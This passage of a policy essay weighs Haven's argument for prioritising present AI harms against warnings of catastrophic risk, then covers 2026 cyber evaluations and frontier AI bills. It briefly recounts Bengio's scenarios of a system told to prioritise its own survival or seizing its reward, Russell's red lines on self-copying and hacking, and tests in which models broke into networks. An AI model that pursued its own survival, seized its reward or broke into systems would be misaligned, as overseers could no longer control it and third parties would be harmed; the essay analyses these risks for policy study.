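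Haven's article does not mention the national security exemption, although she had co-signed a criticism of it four months earlier. OMB had a fair defense, since the order itself had excluded national security systems from the guidance. Haven mentioned that an officer could waive a system's minimum evaluations, but only as an example of something agencies had to justify in public, and she did not ask for limits on that power. She also did not mention her institute's comment or the requests that OMB had turned down. These omissions make the memo look somewhat stronger than it was. They may have been deliberate, because she was using the memo to persuade Congress that AI could be governed, and a list of exceptions would have weakened that argument.

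### The replacement memo

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the final memo with memorandum M-25-21. In it, OMB described agencies as "empowered to drive AI innovation" and told them to maintain strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. Although the administration had revoked the order, Brookings described the new guidance as similar to the old.

Friedler and Selbst compared the two memos in detail and found that M-25-21 kept the minimum practices and the rule against using a system that fails them, which the institute had especially wanted OMB to preserve. The new memo dropped much of the material on bias and equity, and it removed education from the presumed high-risk uses. Two of the six practices that the institute had wanted to protect from waivers dealt with equity and discrimination, so the cuts affected part of what it had considered the bare minimum.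 Friedler and Selbst trace both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics, which may help explain why so much survived a change of president. Friedler had worked on the Biden memo and had some reason to find that it lasted, but the Brookings comparison supports the same conclusion.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, was less reassured. In *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, she argued that the Biden memo was meant to use federal demand to speed up scientific work that the Trump memo seemed to treat "as an obstacle to AI adoption". Both views could be right, since an agency can keep requiring AI tests while losing interest in improving them.

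Comparing the texts cannot show whether agencies were following the rules in 2026. Langevin (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, cites an October 2025 Pew survey in which 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, but this measures public confidence rather than compliance. To judge compliance, researchers would need to compare each agency's inventory with the systems it is known to use, as the institute did with PATTERN, and check whether the required tests took place.

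## The Senate forum: present harms before hypothetical ones

OMB could bind only federal agencies, so rules for landlords, employers and AI companies had to come from Congress. Haven had argued for such rules in December 2023, in her five-page statement to the eighth Insight Forum. She opened by saying that dealing with AI's theoretical risks "begins with addressing the ways AI is harming Americans now". She listed damage to workers' jobs, heavy use of water and energy, racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing.

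The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group listed seventeen guests for the session. Six, including OpenAI's head of preparedness and a co-founder of Anthropic, worked for technology companies or their investors. Three others, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the nonprofit head Malo Bourgon, submitted statements warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, attendees described a clear divide over the extent of the risks.

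### Evidence and unfalsifiable threats

Haven first argued that AI policy should follow evidence. She wrote that technological forecasts become more uncertain the further ahead they reach, and that hypothetical AI threats are "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable". Politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war in the last century had clear evidence of what the weapons do, but she saw no equivalent for AI. She concluded that Congress should not focus "exclusively, or even primarily" on hypothetical threats.

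Haven's statement acknowledged that a doomsday scenario was "to be sure, a risk" and that its possibility was "important to take into account". She disputed only how much attention the risk deserved. This was milder than the Brookings article she had co-signed about three weeks earlier, which called the notion that AI will end humanity "overblown".

Haven cited her institute's director of research for the point about unfalsifiability. Burrell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, had argued that nobody can disprove something that hasn't quite happened yet, and that this makes a frightening future useful to people with money in AI. Burrell also noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had signed a public warning about extinction soon after suggesting that European regulation might drive his company out of Europe. That is a reason to be wary of Altman's motives,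 but it doesn't show whether the danger is real, and it applies less to professors like Bengio and Russell.

A prediction with no date and no mechanism may well be unfalsifiable, but Haven applied the label more widely. Her examples of scenarios that belonged to the realm of thought experiments were a sentient superintelligence that people cannot control and a "hyper-powerful machine" that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It is hard to say what would count as a test for the superintelligence, but an engineer can test for the attacking machine by building a network and letting a model try to break in.

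The word "sentient" also misdescribed what her opponents feared. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) wrote that the problem is competence and that consciousness is irrelevant. A better chess program beats a person whether or not it feels anything.

The nuclear comparison also poses a problem for Haven. The clearest evidence of what atomic bombs do to people came from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and politicians could act on it because the rest of the world had survived. Evidence of that kind would come too late for an event from which humanity might not recover, so even a real risk would fail her test. A workable standard would have to accept evidence about parts of a scenario, such as whether a model can deceive its testers, copy itself or break into computers.

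Haven added that most Americans were concerned about AI in hiring, health care and their private lives, and that lawmakers should respond to their constituents. In a democracy, public concern is a good reason to put these harms on the agenda, but a poll can't measure the size of the other risks.

### The case for acting early

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, conceded part of Haven's premise. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, accepted that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a lab. He still thought the academic work he knew of made catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He gave three ways in which an AI system could end up with harmful goals:

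- someone could deliberately instruct a powerful system to put its own survival first;
- developers do not know how to give a system goals reliably, including safety limits;
- developers train models with rewards and penalties, so a capable system might take control of the reward instead of doing the task.

Bourgon (2023) was more pessimistic in *Written statement*. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He wrote that if developers build such AI before they can align it, the most likely outcome is human extinction, but that present-day systems "do not pose an existential threat". He and Haven therefore roughly agreed about the AI of 2023, but disagreed about whether Congress should wait for stronger evidence before making the risk of extinction a priority.

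Haven and Bourgon also disagreed about how to regulate AI. Haven wrote that doomsday scenarios did not need "an altogether different, alternative approach to regulation". Bourgon told the forum that general AI systems are different and that the regulatory approach of the last fifty years would not be enough (*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, 2023).

Bengio and Russell took much of their approach from existing safety regulation. Bengio wanted regulators to treat a potentially dangerous model as unsafe until its developer proved otherwise, as they do with a new drug. He also wanted them to have the power to stop its development. Russell, too, wanted developers to prove safety before release, and pointed to nuclear power, aviation and medicines. He admitted that "safe" is too vague for a legal requirement, so he proposed starting with a few red lines, such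 as a model copying itself or breaking into other computers. If a system crossed one, regulators would immediately remove it from the market. He did not want Congress to neglect present harms, several of which he thought needed legislation.

Their case is weakest on how much precaution is enough. Bengio argued that decision-makers should act despite the uncertainty because the consequences could be drastic, and Russell argued that it is far better to prepare early and find there is time to spare. Neither quantified the danger. Without at least a rough estimate, the same reasoning could justify expensive precautions against almost any disaster someone can describe.

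Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, was skeptical in a different way from Haven. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), she compared fears of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought halting physics research over the possibility would have been misguided. The comparison is not very close, because physicists could point out that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm, and there is no such record for machines smarter than people.

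Omaar's proposal was better than her analogy. Experts disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, and policymakers could not know who was right. She therefore suggested an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it and plan whom to alert if anyone built it. Companies would take part voluntarily, which is a serious limitation because the company closest to AGI might have the most to hide. Still, Omaar wanted a body dedicated to watching for the hypothetical system, while Haven expected rules for existing systems to serve that purpose.

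Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, was more dismissive, calling fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023).

### Would safeguards for benefits systems catch a dangerous model?

Haven responded to fears of catastrophe by arguing that if Congress legislated against current harms, it would also create "frameworks of protection for future risks as they unfold". She had in mind mandatory testing, impact assessments, human oversight and the option not to use a system.

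If a state office wanted to use software to decide which elderly people get care at home, an impact assessment would cover what data the software was trained on, how often it wrongly rejects people, whether it does so more often for some groups, and how applicants can appeal. But the vendor might have built the software on a general-purpose model that can also find flaws in computer networks. The assessment would not reveal this ability, because the testers would give the model only applications for home care.

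The institutions would be more useful than the tests. Congress would have created a legal duty to evaluate AI, officials with the authority to examine a company's systems, and a group of people who know how to carry out the evaluations. A government with these could add a test for cyberattacks much faster than one starting from nothing.

Haven's own example supports this. She wrote that researchers had tested whether generative AI could create new poisons and bioweapons, and had come to understand "how such a model might present an existential threat to safety". They learned this by testing for weapons, and would not have learned it from an audit for bias. The example also contradicts her claim that such threats are unprovable by definition, since she accepts that an experiment produced evidence about one.

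Haven called the option not to use AI an "irreplaceable policy lever" for people worried about existential threats. That option works when the user is an agency that can decline a faulty product, as under the non-use rule in the draft memo. But a hospital that rejects an unsafe model does not stop a criminal group from using it. Preventing that would require the power to stop the developer from releasing the model, which would bring Haven close to Bengio's position.

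Checks before release can fail too. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that in the summer of 2026 four companies' models, including OpenAI's and Google's, got into real systems during security tests. A law that requires testing would therefore also need rules for containing the model during the test.

Haven and Bourgon agreed more about mandatory testing than their rhetoric suggests. As an interim measure, Bourgon wanted the government to require companies to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results. He noticed that the order might require only the reporting, which would give companies a reason not to run the tests. Haven's call to "mandate rigorous testing, evaluation, and reporting regimes" would have required the tests as well.

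### The infrastructure attacker, three years later

By December 2026 the British government was testing for something like the attacking machine. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) evaluates OpenAI models on a simulated company network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Earlier that year, the institute had reported the first complete success on a different simulated network, by a model that succeeded in three of ten attempts.

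The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. Nor does a test on a company network show that the model could break into a power grid. Because people had told the model to attack, the test provides evidence about misuse but very little about whether an AI system would escape human control.

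Results on real software are more mixed. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cyber rating for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. That is close to the machine Haven described. SecurityWeek reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra this rating and that the model had found two unknown flaws on its own. In the security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for its predecessor, but none in the most difficult category.

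Attackers were also using AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed the rise since September, though the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The capability was therefore largely no longer hypothetical, but the attack on infrastructure was still a forecast.

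Haven had written that there was "currently" no evidence to justify making such scenarios the main focus, which was a defensible judgment in December 2023. Russell's example of AI hacking at the time was a British demonstration in which a language model wrote to a fictional Harvard student about unpaid fees and linked to a fake login page. But Haven was wrong to include attacks by AI among the risks that evidence could not test.

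She can reasonably reply that the British institute did what she had asked Congress to require. It tested a model, measured a new danger in a simulation and published the result. Later in her statement, she listed the hijacking of critical infrastructure among the novel threats that her safeguards could help people discover.

This reply preserves her case for testing but weakens her case for putting hypothetical threats second. The institute had to take the scenario seriously enough to build the network before any model had broken into it. If a legislature had waited for evidence of the threat, it might never have funded the test that produced that evidence.

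### Whose purposes should AI serve?

Haven also argued that alignment, as developers use the term, leaves out whether their intentions are just. A system can be perfectly aligned with a malign government, or with a company's pursuit of profit at the expense of democracy. She doubted that humanity has one "best outcome" to align with. She wanted Congress to make developers consult communities about AI from its design to its retirement, even if companies sometimes had to put the public's wishes ahead of their business interests.

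Her premise is sound, and Bengio shared it. He wrote that even controllable AI could be dangerous in the hands of people seeking economic, political or military dominance. He proposed several government-funded nonprofit labs, with civil society and independent academics represented in their governance.

But public participation also depends on technical alignment. Residents might decide that home care should go first to people who live alone, but their decision matters only if developers can make the software follow it. Bengio and Bourgon both thought no one yet knew how to do this reliably for advanced systems.

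Haven was vague about how participation would work. She cited research that it improves decisions "when done well", but doing it well is easier to imagine for a benefits program with a known group of applicants than for a general-purpose chatbot with users all over the world. She also did not explain who decides when communities disagree, although her own point about humanity's diversity suggests they often would.

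### The roadmap and the bills

In May 2024 the four senators published their policy roadmap. According to their summary of the eighth forum, several participants made a version of Haven's argument about safeguards, saying that dealing with near-term problems would provide "better standing and infrastructure" for handling later ones. The summary does not name the participants, so it is impossible to tell how much of this came from Haven.

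The group's recommendations only partly followed Haven's. The group noted that some experts wanted rules based on computing power and others wanted rules based on use. It asked committees to consider a third approach, based on what AI systems are capable of, which is closer to Russell's red lines than to OMB's presumption list. It also wanted committees to define AGI and assess its likelihood and risks, as Omaar might have hoped. The group supported a comprehensive privacy law and the consistent application of civil rights law to AI, and Haven could be pleased with both. But for the most part, it only encouraged committees to consider or explore ideas. Its most concrete commitment was a funding target of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense.

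Thirteen civil society organizations answered the roadmap with a "shadow report", Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). They accused Schumer of stalling regulation with private, industry-dominated forums and then offering public money without binding protections. By their count, 41% of the forum participants had ties to the technology industry. Data & Society is not listed among the contributors or the organizations that signed, though one of its researchers, Meg Young, signed as an individual. The institute's absence doesn't show that Haven approved of the roadmap.

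Public Knowledge, an advocacy group whose president had taken part in the privacy forum, was more generous. It welcomed the attention to existing harms but found no vision for lasting oversight, and it wanted an expert regulator for digital technology.

Haven called for legislation again in her March 2024 article on the final memo. By December 2026, however, the major proposals on frontier AI began with the dangers she had placed second. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, describes three, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

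- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the regulator these powers but would not itself set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much as Bengio and Russell had proposed.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

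If Congress passed one of these, it would test Haven's argument in reverse. The new regulator would have staff, legal powers and access to the models, all of which could help with present harms. But evaluators looking for cyberattacks would be unlikely to notice a biased home-care program, just as the home-care office would be unlikely to notice a cyberweapon.
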